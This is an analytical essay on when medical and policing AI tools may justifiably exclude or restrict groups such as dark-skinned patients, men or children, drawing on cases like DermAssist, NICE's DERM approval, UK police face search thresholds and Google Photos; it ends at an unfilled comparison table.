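Sending every group B case to a human protects B's members from errors that a confidence threshold would let through. It also denies them a tool that other patients can use, possibly because of their skin colour or sex. Vandersluis and Savulescu argue that this is sometimes right, even when the group has a history of mistreatment. Their argument has four premises:

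1. The tool benefits the group with plenty of training data.
2. It would harm the group with little training data.
3. People in the excluded group keep the care they already had, so exclusion doesn't make them worse off.
4. Delaying the tool for everyone would be levelling down.

If all four are true, exclusion is better than either releasing the tool to everyone or delaying it.

### The breast cancer tool and DermAssist

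Researchers at the University of Cambridge trained the breast cancer model mentioned earlier only on women, using almost a million patient records, and released it only for women. It predicts how patients will fare under different treatments. About 300,000 Americans develop breast cancer each year, very few of them men. The disease also presents differently in men, so developers can't easily extend a model of female patients to them. Men with breast cancer are 35% more likely to die of it than women, so the tool leaves out the patients with the worse outlook. Vandersluis and Savulescu still think the researchers chose correctly, because holding the tool back would have denied many women a benefit without helping any man.

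Their harder case is DermAssist, a Google phone app that identifies skin conditions, including melanoma. Google released it in Europe in 2021 to people of all skin tones. Only 46 of the 16,530 training images and one of the 4,146 validation images showed the darkest skin type on the Fitzpatrick scale, which dermatologists use to classify skin. By the formula given earlier for tests with no errors, a correct answer on that one validation image is compatible with any error rate up to 95%. Google said it had gathered more data before the launch, but it had published nothing about the app's performance in real use.

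Vandersluis and Savulescu therefore could not tell whether the app helped or harmed dark-skinned users. They ask what Google should have done if it helped light-skinned people and harmed dark-skinned people. Their answer is to offer it only to light-skinned people, under these conditions:

- The developer tells the excluded people why they are excluded and when they can expect that to change.
- Health services make human diagnosis easier and cheaper for them to get, and train clinicians to assess them better.
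- The developer urgently collects the missing data.
- Regulators check that the exclusion has a good scientific reason and that work on ending it stays on schedule. Governments help to pay where a private company can't.

If the app instead gave dark-skinned users many false alarms but led to treatment for more of their cancers, the paper supports releasing it to everyone, with accuracy figures for each group.

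They also think exclusion is easier to justify when nobody can collect the missing data soon. This applies better to the Cambridge researchers, who had a small budget, than to Google, which was worth about $1.5 trillion. The authors concede that Google could presumably afford representative images, but assume for the sake of argument that money could not have solved the problem quickly. Without that assumption, their reasoning supports at most a short exclusion while Google gathers the images.

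### Harm compared with what?

Whether a tool harms a group depends on what the group's members would get without it. For people who have no dermatologist, an unreliable app might be better than nothing, or it might be worse if it falsely reassures them and they stop looking for help. Vandersluis and Savulescu note that dark-skinned patients generally have less access to health care, so the people a developer excludes may also be those who have the fewest alternatives to the app. Promising them better human care answers this objection only if that care is available when the exclusion begins.

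A tool can also be less accurate for one group and still help it. Muyskens, Ballantyne and colleagues (2024), in *The Permissibility of Biased AI in a Biased World*, studied a Singaporean AI that examines photographs of the eye for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can cause blindness. These are its results for disease serious enough to need a specialist:

| | Disease detected | Healthy patients cleared |
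|---|---|---|
| AI, Malay patients | 97.1% | 82% |
| AI, Indian patients | 99.3% | 73% |
| AI, Chinese patients | 100% | 76% |
| Human graders | as low as 90% | 99% |

Malays make up at least 20% of Singapore's diabetic patients but only 7.3% of those referred to specialists for this disease. If biased grading explained the whole gap, the AI would greatly reduce it. If the cause were that fewer Malays attend screening, the AI would widen the gap slightly, and the Malay share of referrals would fall to 7.1%.

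Muyskens and colleagues conclude that Singapore may use the tool for everyone even if it widens the gap, because it detects more of the disease in every group, including Malays. They also recommend making screening more accessible to Malay patients. Savulescu co-wrote both papers, and their conclusions are consistent. Both depend on how the tool compares with the care the group would otherwise get.

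However, the conclusion about Singapore depends on how clinics use the AI. Its designers intended it as a first filter, with human graders reviewing the images it flags. If those graders still miss 10% of the diseased eyes they see, no group's detection rate can exceed 90%. If their misses are also unrelated to the AI's, the rate is 90% for Chinese patients and about 87% for Malay patients, which for Malays is slightly lower than with human grading alone. Malay patients would then gain only if the time saved allowed clinics to screen more people. Skipping the human review would preserve the AI's high detection rate, but the AI would wrongly refer 180 of every 1,000 healthy Malay patients, compared with 10 under human grading.

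In *Public Justification and Normatively Meaningful Bias*, Muralidharan, Savulescu and Schaefer (2025) vary how much disease an AI detects in a minority group to see when different theories of justice would object to using it for everyone. They assume that human graders detect 90% of the disease in both groups and that the AI detects 100% of it in the majority. The table shows how each theory judges the AI at different minority detection rates.

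| Theory of justice | AI detects 97% in the minority | AI detects 89% in the minority |
|---|---|---|
| Strong egalitarian: any inequality is wrong overall | Wrong | Wrong |
| Moderate egalitarian: inequality is bad but can be outweighed | Wrong in one respect, possibly right overall | Wrong |
| Prioritarian: benefits to the worse off count for more | Possibly justified, with a duty to keep improving it | Wrong |
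| Sufficientarian: everyone must have enough | Not unjust | Wrong, because care falls below the accepted standard |
| Libertarian: force and deception are wrong | Not unjust | Wrong, because patients expect the accepted standard |

If the AI is 89% accurate for the minority, using it only for the majority is better for the minority and no worse for anyone else. If it is 97% accurate for them, exclusion would deprive them of a better test than the one they have. The ethical case for exclusion therefore depends on whether the AI is less accurate for the minority than existing care, but a hospital may not be able to tell. It would need to test the AI on roughly 7,000 minority patients who have the disease to have an 80% chance of distinguishing 89% accuracy from 90% at the usual 5% significance level.

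Muralidharan and colleagues also argue that regulators and campaigners should call an algorithm biased only when it is biased under every reasonable theory of justice. This makes the most permissive reasonable theory the standard for everyone. Egalitarians have little reason to accept the rule, since they could never impose their own standard and would have to live with the results of the permissive one.

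### When care stays the same and the gap grows

Exclusion can affect people who never use the tool. Critics of DermAssist feared that its false alarms would flood doctors' offices with healthy people. Suppose a dermatology clinic is already full, with 1,000 appointments a month, and the app sends it another 200 light-skinned patients. Dark-skinned patients, who don't have the app, are then worse off because they wait longer too. Their waits would shorten if the app instead settled enough cases to free up appointments. Vandersluis and Savulescu limit their conclusion about past injustice to cases where the excluded group's care stays unchanged. A health service can confirm this only by tracking that group's waiting times and results after the release.

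Even if care stays the same, the gap between the groups grows. The philosopher John Rawls held that inequalities are just only if they benefit the worst off. *Towards a pragmatist dealing with algorithmic bias in medical machine learning* proposes his principle as a safeguard against sacrificing a vulnerable minority for the majority. On a strict reading, the principle forbids exclusion, since a light-skinned patient's earlier diagnosis does nothing for a dark-skinned patient. Rawls also described a version that favours exclusion over delay, because it ranks policies by how well the worst-off group fares and, if that is equal, by how well the next worst-off group fares.

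Vandersluis and Savulescu suggest that excluded people benefit indirectly, because others discover the faults in the first release and because a successful tool makes it more urgent to collect the missing data. If both effects are real, exclusion could satisfy even the strict reading. But a developer may lose interest in a small group once the large one has a working product.

### Is levelling down always wrong?

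The philosopher Derek Parfit used levelling down as an objection to egalitarianism. If equality is good in itself, then blinding everyone who can see would be an improvement in one respect, because it would make them equal to the blind. Parfit found this hard to believe. The objection draws much of its force from what he called the *Person-affecting Claim*, roughly that an outcome can't be worse if it is worse for nobody.

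Savulescu had relied on the same objection during the COVID-19 pandemic, when he and Cameron argued for isolating only the elderly instead of locking everyone down. Hughes (*Lockdown is not levelling down*, 2020) replied that the Person-affecting Claim is disputable. Parfit himself described cases that count against it. For example, a policy that uses up natural resources may also change who is born. The people who later live in poverty would not have existed without the policy, so they can't say it made them worse off, but most people still think it made the future worse.

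*Total lockdown and fairness towards the sufferer* (2024) defends levelling down more directly. It argues that a shared restriction can express a commitment to people's equal moral worth, and that this outweighs some gains in well-being. It adds that some interests in free movement are not fundamental enough to justify sacrificing equality. The argument is therefore weaker for a tool that diagnoses melanoma or breast cancer, where early diagnosis can save a life, than for one that only makes appointments more convenient.

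Most egalitarians also value well-being, so they can say that levelling down is better in one respect and worse overall. Gustafsson (2020), in *The Levelling-Down Objection and the Additive Measure of the Badness of Inequality*, argues that on one way of measuring inequality, this reply requires them to give equality very little weight. For example, suppose the badness of inequality is the sum of the gaps between every pair of people, and one person in a town of 1,001 is better off than the other 1,000, who are all equal. Taking one unit of well-being from that person reduces 1,000 gaps by one unit each. An egalitarian who denies that this is an improvement overall must count a unit of gap as no more than a thousandth of a unit of well-being.

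Hughes's other point is a stronger objection to exclusion. A policy levels down only if it benefits nobody, and he argues that a general lockdown did benefit the people who would have fared worse under selective isolation. Delaying an AI tool is likewise not levelling down if it brings the excluded group a working version sooner. Whether the fourth premise holds therefore depends on what developers would do during the delay.

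### Past injustice and the priority view

Denying dark-skinned people emergency care would plainly be racist. Vandersluis and Savulescu distinguish this from withholding a melanoma tool from them, because a hospital can open its emergency room to everyone by changing a policy, but it can't provide an accurate tool for dark skin if nobody knows how to build one. They admit that the distinction is not sharp, since the knowledge may be missing because researchers made too little effort to reach dark-skinned patients, or because abuses such as the Tuskegee syphilis experiments made people wary of taking part in research.

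Goetz and colleagues make a related distinction between excluding a group for biological reasons, such as differences between male and female breast cancer, and excluding it for social reasons, which can perpetuate past injustice. Both kinds of reason apply to melanoma. It is rarer in dark skin and looks different there, but unequal care also contributes to the shortage of images of melanoma in dark skin.

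Vandersluis and Savulescu weigh the disadvantage using Parfit's *priority view*. It holds that a benefit counts for more when it goes to someone who is worse off, although a large enough benefit to better-off people can still outweigh it. They conclude that an early release would be justified if the app gives light-skinned patients large benefits, which they describe as unproven.

The view gives no figure for the extra weight, but a calculation shows how much delay would require. Suppose that every patient gains equally from each month with a working tool, and let *w* be the weight on a benefit to the excluded group. Delay is better only if

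*w* × (excluded patients) × (months gained) > (other patients) × (months lost)

There are about 30 light-skinned melanoma patients for every dark-skinned one. If a year's delay brought a tool for dark skin forward by a year, *w* would have to exceed 30. If it brought the tool forward by only three months, *w* would have to exceed 120. Dark-skinned patients often get their diagnoses later and may have more to gain, so if each gained three times as much, the threshold of 30 would fall to 10. For breast cancer, with 100 women for every man, *w* would have to exceed 100 if a year's delay brought a tool for men forward by a year.

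If delay does not benefit the excluded group, the left side is zero whatever the weight. Delay is then unjustified under the priority view, however badly the group has been treated in the past. Past injustice matters only if delay would speed up the inclusive version, or when a government decides how much to spend on the missing data and on better human care.

American kidney allocation is a precedent for accepting a smaller total benefit to treat racial groups more equally. *Hammer or Measuring Tape?* (Heinrichs, 2023) describes a policy that aimed to get the most years of healthy life from each donated kidney. The policy ignored race, but it gave people of colour fewer transplants, because most donors were white and tissue matching affects how long a transplant lasts. A reformed policy gave matching less weight, which moved some kidneys to patients of colour but somewhat reduced the total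 benefit. However, a kidney that one patient doesn't receive can go to another, whereas withholding an algorithm from light-skinned patients frees nothing for anyone else. The precedent therefore supports spending more on dark-skinned patients, but gives little support for delaying light-skinned patients' access to the algorithm.

### Does permission to exclude weaken the incentive to include?

Letting a company exclude a group can remove most of its commercial reason to make the product work for them. Suppose a skin-cancer app could earn $30 million a year from light-skinned users and $1 million from dark-skinned users, and making it work on dark skin would cost $10 million. If regulators forbid release until the app works for everyone, the company spends $10 million to earn $31 million a year. If they allow exclusion, the same spending adds only $1 million a year and takes ten years to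 recover.

A ban on exclusion can also backfire. If the missing data cost $500 million, the company might abandon the app and nobody would get it. And if no regulator enforces either rule, the company can sell the app to everyone and earn $31 million without fixing it. Exclusion gives it slightly more incentive to fix the app, because it loses $1 million a year until the app works on dark skin. Vandersluis and Savulescu similarly warn that the status quo is not neutral, since existing products may already underperform for minorities without any disclosure.

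They accept that permission to release a "majority" version might lead companies to neglect minorities even more. They propose regulation to address this, so their ethical argument depends on an institution that can judge a company's scientific excuse and hold the company to a timetable. Where no such institution exists, their own conditions are not met.

### Groups that stay out or that nobody can pick out

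For some groups, there may never be enough data. Vandersluis and Savulescu reply that the main danger to very small groups is that an AI will serve them by accident, and that some may need human services permanently. They also say that developers should keep collecting data on disadvantaged groups even when this is no longer the most efficient use of money. Permanent exclusion is reasonable as protection, but much of the original justification was that exclusion would be short-term. It also requires a permanent commitment to good human care, which becomes harder to sustain if AI takes over everyone else's cases and fewer clinicians practise the skill.

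A developer also has to identify the people it wants to exclude. Goetz and colleagues note that detectors for unfamiliar cases can fail in the same way as the model they are supposed to guard. They recommend always involving a human when the result directly affects a patient. Vandersluis and Savulescu conclude that if there is no workable way to exclude people, the developer should delay the tool until it works reasonably well for those it would otherwise harm.

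Taken strictly, that rule would block almost every medical AI, because anyone who searches hard enough will usually find some small group for which a model does badly. The breast cancer tool might have to exclude trans women and very young women as well as men. Vandersluis and Savulescu leave open how much inclusion a tool needs before release. *What makes clinical machine learning fair?* offers a partial answer, which is that developers should consider the size of a gap, how many people it affects and how serious the risks are. Under this approach, developers would leave minor gaps uncorrected even when they are statistically significant. They can apply these criteria only after someone has identified the affected group.

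### Levelling up instead

Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell applied the levelling-down objection to algorithms in 2023. According to *Resource-constrained Fairness* (2024), they observed that methods for enforcing fairness often reduce harm to some groups while increasing it for others. Suppose an AI detects 90% of cancers in group A and 70% in group B. A developer could satisfy a rule requiring equal detection rates by lowering A's rate to 70%. Mittelstadt and his colleagues proposed *levelling up* instead, which sets a minimum that every group must reach. If the minimum were 85%, the developer would have to improve B's rate and could not lower A's to 70%. Excluding group B from the AI would also meet this standard if human doctors detected at least 85% of B's cancers.

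Setting a minimum does not fully remove the problem. *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?* (2024) points out that a rule can require the same share of each group to clear a threshold, and that a developer could satisfy it by lowering the share in every group. It also distinguishes equality as a goal from equality as a check for structural injustice. Unequal error rates can be a good reason to investigate a hospital without being a reason to make anyone's care worse.

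A shortage of resources can also force levelling down. If a hospital is already performing all 1,000 biopsies it has capacity for, it can offer more to group B only by offering fewer to group A. *Resource-constrained Fairness* distinguishes this from levelling down caused by a badly designed fairness method.

The most direct reply to the 2024 case for exclusion, *Levelling up as a fair solution in AI enabled cancer screening* (Abdulrahman and Trengove, 2025), recommends levelling up by adjusting the threshold for the badly served group. Abdulrahman and Trengove work at GSK.ai, the AI group of the drug company GSK, as does Vandersluis. They base their proposal on bowel cancer screening, which measures blood in the stool. At any given cutoff, the test misses more cancers in women than in men. England refers everyone above 120 micrograms per gram for further investigation. Sweden set its cutoffs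 at 40 for women and 80 for men, which made detection more equal but sent more healthy women for a colonoscopy.

Abdulrahman and Trengove would apply the same method to AI when it underdiagnoses a group, follow-up tests carry little risk, and a human checks positive results. They argue that colonoscopy is low-risk enough, citing a trial in which about 12,000 procedures caused no perforations or deaths within 30 days. The health service also needs enough capacity for the extra tests.

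Adjusting the cutoff for a group is better than excluding it when the model ranks the group's cases correctly and only the cutoff is wrong. If a model can't distinguish a melanoma from a harmless mole on dark skin, a lower cutoff mostly adds false alarms. The trade-off is worse when the disease is rare. Suppose that 10 of every 10,000 dark-skinned users have melanoma, and that a lower cutoff raises detection from 70% to 90% but also raises the false alarm rate among healthy users from 10% to 20%. The app finds two more cancers and wrongly alarms about 1,000 more people. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the harm of a needless appointment and on how many dermatologists are available, but it is a much harder choice than the Swedish one.

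### When the limit itself may be discrimination

Vandersluis and Savulescu acknowledge that exclusion criteria may rely on protected characteristics, so the law in many countries may favour tools that everyone can use. That preference could delay everyone's access to a tool, or expose people to harm that excluding them would have prevented.

In Britain's Equality Act 2010, "race" includes colour, so a label restricting an app to people with light skin would explicitly distinguish between users by race. Good intentions are no defence, as *James v Eastleigh Borough Council* (1990) shows. The council let people of state pension age swim free, when that age was 60 for women and 65 for men. The House of Lords found direct sex discrimination against a 61-year-old man, although the council had only meant to help pensioners.

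A developer could still argue that sending someone to a dermatologist instead of an unreliable app is not less favourable treatment. That defence would be strongest if the developer had measured the app's failures on dark skin and the dermatologist could see the patient promptly. With one validation image, Google would have had little evidence that its app worked badly for the people it turned away. Age limits are easier to defend because British law lets a service provider justify direct age discrimination as a proportionate way of achieving a legitimate aim.

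Who bears the harm matters more in human rights law. *Medical artificial intelligence and the right to health* argues that better results overall are not enough if the people left worse off come disproportionately from groups already suffering structural injustice. This is a strong objection to giving everyone a tool that harms a disadvantaged minority, but it applies to excluding that minority only if their care gets worse as a result, for example through longer queues.

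Abdulrahman and Trengove's remedy also requires naming the group. They expect thresholds set by race to be more controversial than those set by sex because of the history of race-based medicine. A developer could avoid naming a group by having the app reject photographs that differ too much from its training images. As with an uncertainty threshold, the developer could probably defend this as a neutral rule even if it mostly affected dark-skinned users. The law therefore gives developers a reason to prefer this method, although a limit based on skin type may protect the excluded group more reliably.

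## Whether a temporary exclusion ends when it should

Vandersluis and Savulescu accept exclusion provided that the developer collects the missing data and a regulator keeps that work on schedule. A restriction meant to be temporary can break this condition in two ways, both of which have happened. The operator may lift it before anyone has repaired the system and expose the group to the old errors again, or it may stay in force for years because nobody has a reason to end it.

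### A skin cancer tool with a three-year deadline

When a family doctor in England suspects skin cancer, the hospital can often assess the patient from photographs instead of in person. DERM (Deep Ensemble for Recognition of Malignancy), made by Skin Analytics, examines these photographs and can move patients with harmless lesions out of the urgent queue, with or without a clinician checking its answer. In May 2025 NICE, which advises the NHS on which treatments to use, recommended DERM for three years on condition that the company gathers more evidence. During that time, a health professional must also review lesions on black or brown skin (types 5 and 6 on the Fitzpatrick scale).

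NICE requires this second read because most of the data on DERM come from white skin, not because it knows of a fault. According to NICE's *Equality impact assessment*, recent data on skin types 5 and 6 showed no missed cancers, but the committee considered the sample too small to be conclusive. The most dangerous skin cancers are 20 to 30 times more likely in white people, so cases on dark skin accumulate slowly. Black and Asian patients who get these cancers are more likely to die of them, even when doctors catch them at the same stage.

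The restriction is milder than the exclusion that Vandersluis and Savulescu discuss. Patients with dark skin still get DERM's assessment, plus a second read by a human that a white patient may not get, though they may have to wait longer for it. The second read also helped bring DERM into use. The committee's draft recommended only further research. After a public consultation, the committee allowed conditional use with the second read as one of the safeguards, although nobody had presented new data on dark skin since the draft.

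NICE's *Evidence generation plan for artificial intelligence (AI) technologies* (2025) lists two kinds of evidence the committee needs before it can recommend DERM permanently: its effect on workload, costs and waiting, and its accuracy on skin types 5 and 6. The company can compare clinics that use DERM with similar clinics that don't, or compare a clinic before and after it adopts the tool. Either way, it should record each patient's skin type and ethnicity, the accuracy of the diagnoses, and the cases where DERM and the clinicians disagreed. NICE checks progress after six months and then every year. It can extend the deadline, around May 2028, or withdraw its recommendation if the data are late or unlikely to answer the questions.

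Permission to exclude a small group weakens the incentive to include it, and these terms partly restore that incentive. Skin Analytics could lose its recommendation for white patients too if it fails to produce evidence on dark skin, and it must organise the funding for that evidence itself. The strength of this pressure depends on whether NICE would withdraw a tool that hospitals had come to rely on. NICE at least tells hospitals to allow for a change in its advice when they negotiate contract lengths.

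### What three years of data can show

The plan does not say how accurate DERM must be on dark skin, or how many cases would be enough. A rough calculation suggests that three years may not be. Suppose DERM assesses 200,000 patients in that time, 3% of them have skin type 5 or 6, and 0.5% of those have a dangerous cancer. That makes 6,000 patients with dark skin and 30 cancers. If DERM catches all 30, the formula for tests with no errors gives an upper bound on its miss rate of

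1 − 0.05^(1/30) ≈ 9.5%

so it could still be missing almost one cancer in ten. To bring the bound below 5%, the company would need 59 cancers without a miss, which at the same pace would take nearly six years.

False alarms are much easier to measure than missed cancers, because almost all of the 6,000 patients have harmless lesions. If DERM wrongly flagged 30% of these, the company could estimate that rate to within about 1.2 percentage points. In 2028 NICE could therefore know quite precisely how often DERM raises false alarms for patients with dark skin but still be unsure how often it misses their cancers. Data from countries with more dark-skinned patients would help, provided that the cameras and clinics are similar.

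Even the 30 cancers may be hard to find. When DERM and the reviewer both clear a lesion, the patient usually has no biopsy, so an error is discovered only if the cancer is diagnosed later. The plan suggests using the national cancer registry, which would identify many of these cases but add to the delay.

How clinics decide who has dark skin also matters. Experts advised NICE to have studies measure skin tone with a spectrophotometer, an instrument that estimates melanin more accurately than the Fitzpatrick scale, but the plan accepts the Fitzpatrick scale or any other validated one. If a nurse records a type 5 patient as type 4, the patient loses the second read and their results go into the wrong group.

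If the evidence is still thin in 2028, the easiest decision will be to keep the second read, and the measure would then no longer be temporary. In the example, the second read covers only 3% of patients, so hospitals would lose little of the time DERM saves.

Some other limits on DERM have no deadline. It can't assess lesions on the palms or soles, which go straight to a dermatologist. NICE notes that people with black and brown skin are more likely to have lesions there, and that these lesions carry a higher risk of cancer. So even if DERM proves accurate on the dark skin it examines, a larger share of these patients' cases will still go to dermatologists. DERM is also not for patients under 18, and the plan doesn't ask the company to collect data on them.

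### A police safeguard that lasted a month

British police can try to identify a suspect by comparing a picture, such as a still from a security camera, with about 19 million custody photographs in the Police National Database. The software scores each photograph's similarity to the picture and returns those above a threshold. A trained user looks through the results and passes any likely match to an investigator. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) reports about 25,000 searches a month.

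The Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, commissioned the National Physical Laboratory to test the software. One of its measures was the false positive rate, the share of searches that return a wrong person when the right one isn't in the database. At a low threshold the Laboratory found large differences:

| Person in the picture | False positive rate |
|---|---|
| White | 0.04% |
| Asian | 4.0% |
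| Black | 5.5% |
| Black women | 9.9% |

Out of 1,000 searches for Black women who are not in the database, about 99 would bring up somebody else. For white people the number is less than one.

Raising the threshold is a form of abstention, because the software then returns nothing unless a photograph is a very close match. Police get fewer wrong faces, but they also miss some right ones. Because one threshold applies to everyone, the group with the highest scores for wrong faces determines how far it has to rise. Suppose the highest score for a wrong person follows a bell curve of the same width in every group. The threshold that gives a 0.04% rate of wrong matches for white people is then 3.35 standard deviations above their average, but only 1.29 above the average for Black women. To give Black women the same rate, the threshold would have to rise by another 2.1 standard deviations for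 all searches, and a blurred picture of a white suspect might then fail to match his own custody photograph.

In *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, Wilding and Boffey report from internal documents that police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024 and ordered a higher threshold for a match. The change reduced the bias considerably, but it also cut the share of searches that returned a possible match from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that "a once effective tactic" was now of limited benefit, and the chiefs reversed the decision the following month. At 25,000 searches a month, the higher threshold would have meant about 10,500 fewer searches with a possible match each month.

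#### Who paid for each setting

Nobody has published how many of the lost leads were correct, but the Laboratory's rates allow a rough estimate. Even if every search had the 9.9% false positive rate for Black women, searches that returned only wrong faces would account for at most about 10 of the 56 percentage points, so at least 46% of searches would have found the right person. After the change, at most 14% could have done so. On these figures, the police lost more than two thirds of their correct leads because of the higher threshold, which would have harmed some victims of crime too.

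The estimate is uncertain because the police and the Home Office would not say which threshold is in use, and pictures from real crimes may be worse than those in the test. If real searches bring up many more wrong faces than the test did, the police lost fewer good leads, but the low threshold also puts more innocent people at risk. The forces complained that they had fewer leads, but this does not show how much they lost, because those leads include both right and wrong matches.

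The burden of the low threshold falls on people who have been in custody before and resemble a suspect. The Laboratory found that the software suggests wrong matches more often for women, Black people and those aged 40 and under. According to the documents that Wilding and Boffey saw, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches by November 2025, but it is unknown how many people had been questioned after a wrong match. Police notice at once when they lose a lead, whereas somebody who answers an officer's questions may never learn that software produced their name.

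Police use stricter settings for live cameras, which compare passers-by with a list of wanted people. At those settings, the Laboratory found no statistically significant differences by gender, age or ethnicity, according to Hanson (2026), in *Biometrics*, a minister's written answer to Parliament. The test used a list of 10,000 images, so there were far fewer faces to match by mistake than in a database of 19 million. Officers also find out quickly when a live alert is wrong, because the person is standing in front of them.

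#### Who knew, and who could object

The restriction was easy to reverse because the police had imposed it on themselves. The Home Office gives forces no guidance on thresholds. Jones (2026) explained in *Police*, another written answer to Parliament, that a chief constable sets the threshold for all forces on behalf of the National Police Chiefs' Council, balancing fairness against the need to find true matches. Public bodies must by law have due regard to equality in decisions like this one, but that duty does not commit them to a particular threshold.

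Outsiders could not object to a reversal they had not heard about. The Laboratory shared its first findings with the Home Office in March 2024, and ministers learned of the bias that October, according to Jones. (The dates are a little puzzling, since Hanson (2025), in *Biometrics*, gives March 2024 as the month the testing contracts were agreed.) The Home Office published the results in December 2025, more than a year after the chiefs raised the threshold and lowered it again. Britain's data protection regulator, the ICO, learned of the bias only the week before it responded. In its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), the deputy commissioner called this disappointing, given the ICO's regular meetings with the Home Office and police bodies.

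### Human checks in place of the threshold

After the threshold returned to its old level, protection depended on the people who review the results. The Home Office says that a trained user and an investigator assess every possible match, that a match is intelligence and not evidence, and that officers must find other evidence before they act. It responded to the test results partly by reissuing the training and guidance.

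The police inspectorate, HMICFRS, reported on these checks in November 2026. Some investigators "didn't know that RFR [retrospective facial recognition] results were intelligence rather than evidence", according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which summarises the Guardian's coverage. Some did not look for enough other evidence before acting on a possible match. In a small number of cases, officers relied so heavily on the result that they took inappropriate action. The inspectors also found that the software was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities.

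This undermines the argument that human review makes a biased threshold acceptable. Many officers may do the checks properly, and the inspectors found serious failures in only a few cases. But the people on whom the software makes most of its errors need the most careful review, and they can't count on getting it. The galaxy experiment described earlier suggests that reviewers' accuracy may also depend on the mix of cases they see.

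The inspectors found other faults that increase the number of wrong matches. Some users searched with blurred pictures or pictures of several people. Forces had also kept custody photographs that they should have deleted. If *ε* is the chance that a given wrong photograph scores above the threshold, the chance that at least one of *N* photographs does so is

1 − (1 − *ε*)^*N*

assuming that the scores are independent. When this chance is small it is close to *N* times *ε*, so a database twice the size produces nearly twice as many false positives. The people whose photographs should no longer be there bear part of that risk.

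Poor records make all of this harder to correct. CaraComp's *Facial recognition technology* (2026), in its account of the inspection, notes that police do not always log their use of the software, so a suspect may be unable to find out why officers became interested in them. CaraComp, which sells face-comparison software, also reports that the inspectorate counted 291,341 searches in the year to March 2026, 74% of which returned at least one possible match. If the 74% measures the same thing as the earlier figure, searches now return a possible match more often than they did before the chiefs tried the higher threshold.

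The data protection regulator reached a similar view. Its audits found that police forces complied better when using live cameras than when searching stored photographs, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition Rollouts*. Earlier, in 2025, the inspectorate itself had urged forces to "fully exploit" the face search and to check pictures against the database before closing any investigation, as Biometric Update's *UK police urged to increase use of FRT* reported. An outside inspector can give conflicting advice if its job is both to make policing fairer and to increase the number of crimes solved.

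### The replacement that keeps moving

The Home Office has bought a new algorithm from the French company Idemia and promised to test it in real police work, but the date has slipped. In December 2025 it expected the test "early next year". In February and March 2026, ministers said it would take place "in the coming months". There is no sign that police have started to use the new algorithm routinely. The inspectors' finding of continued bias in November suggests that the old one was still running more than two years after the chiefs first learned of the problem.

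The new algorithm may well fix the problem. According to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of its tests, it can search accurately at settings where its performance does not vary significantly between demographic groups. Because of the small samples discussed earlier, this does not prove equal performance, but it would be a large improvement on a hundredfold difference. The result also depends on the setting, which the Home Office says police can change nationally as a matter of operational policy. If forces find that the recommended threshold gives them too few leads, they can lower it, as they did in 2024.

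The government has since proposed a stronger check. The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026), published a week before the inspectors' findings, announced plans for a law on police face recognition and a new independent body that can monitor compliance and enforce standards. The body would help most if it could see test results as soon as they exist and had a say over thresholds. Until Parliament passes the law, the police decide how much bias to accept and for how long.

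### Children and adult-only devices

In many cases nobody is working to lift the adult-only limits on medical AI, though none were lifted too early. DERM is limited to people aged 18 and over, and Apple's blood pressure feature to those aged 22 and over, the age at which patients are no longer classed as paediatric under American device regulation. Such limits are sensible when a company has no data on children. For example, an infant's chest X-ray shows a large thymus, a gland that shrinks with age, and a model trained on adults could mistake it for a mass.

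Devices that work for children are difficult even to count, because manufacturers often don't publish the ages of the people in their tests. *A scoping review of reporting gaps in FDA-approved AI medical devices* (2024) examined the public summaries of 692 devices. 81.6% of the summaries did not report the age of the people studied. Only 9% included a prospective study of how the device performs after release, the kind of study that could gradually extend a device to new patients.

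A clinician treating a child can work without the tool, look for one of the few designed for children, such as software that estimates bone age from a hand X-ray, or use the adult tool anyway. American doctors may legally use an authorised device outside its label if they judge it right for the patient. An adults-only label therefore shifts the decision to the doctor and doesn't necessarily prevent the device from being used on children. The doctor usually has no measurements of its accuracy in children, and the developer learns nothing from the case unless the hospital records what happened and shares it.

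Medicines used to have much the same problem, but since 2003 American law has let the FDA require the makers of many new drugs to study them in children. Another law gives a company six more months of protection from competitors if it carries out paediatric studies that the FDA asks for. Device makers have no comparable general duty. Those who apply for full premarket approval must provide readily available information about children with the disease, but nearly all AI devices reach the market by a simpler route.

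Companies also stand to earn less from children's devices than from adults', and the studies are harder. Children's bodies change so much that one test group may not be enough, and the FDA commonly distinguishes newborns, infants, children and adolescents. To show with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 5% in each group, a developer would need at least 59 cases per group without an error, or 236 in all, and many more if the model makes any mistakes. That is a modest number for a common condition. But without a duty or a reward for doing these studies, a company can keep the age limit and sell its device to adults indefinitely.

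### Google's block on gorillas

In June 2015 the software developer Jacky Alciné found that Google Photos, an app that sorts pictures by what they show, had labelled photos of him and a friend, both Black, as gorillas. Google apologised and stopped the app from using the label. The company described the problem as something to fix, and people could reasonably have expected the block to be brief.

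Google Photos' block on the gorilla label lasted at least eight years. In January 2018 Tom Simonite of Wired tested the app with tens of thousands of animal pictures and reported in *When It Comes to Gorillas, Google Photos Remains Blind* that searches for gorillas, chimpanzees and monkeys found nothing. Google confirmed it was still blocking the gorilla label. Nico Grant and Kashmir Hill of the New York Times repeated the test in May 2023, in *Google's Photo App Still Can't Find Gorillas*, and got the same result. Google told them that the benefit of such labels "does not outweigh the risk of harm".

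That judgement may be right. Suppose labelling a person as a gorilla is 10,000 times as bad as failing to label a gorilla. By the reasoning behind Chow's rule, the app should use the label only when the chance that the picture shows a person is below about 1 in 10,000. Almost nobody needs an app to find their gorilla pictures, and across billions of photographs even a very good model would sometimes label a person as a gorilla.

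Still, image recognition had improved greatly by 2023, and technical difficulty alone probably doesn't explain why Google kept the block. The company had little to gain from lifting it and could expect an international scandal if the error returned. No regulator had set a date for lifting it or asked for test results. Outsiders also couldn't tell whether Google had fixed the fault, because the block stopped the app from using the label at all. The model could still make subtler mistakes about Black people that no filter catches.

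The people the block protected lost almost nothing by it, so its length is much less troubling than a long exclusion from a cancer test would be. Its history is more useful as a warning of how long a restriction can last when it doesn't burden its operator.

### What brings a restriction to an end

| | DERM, dark skin | Police threshold | Adult-only devices | Google Photos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
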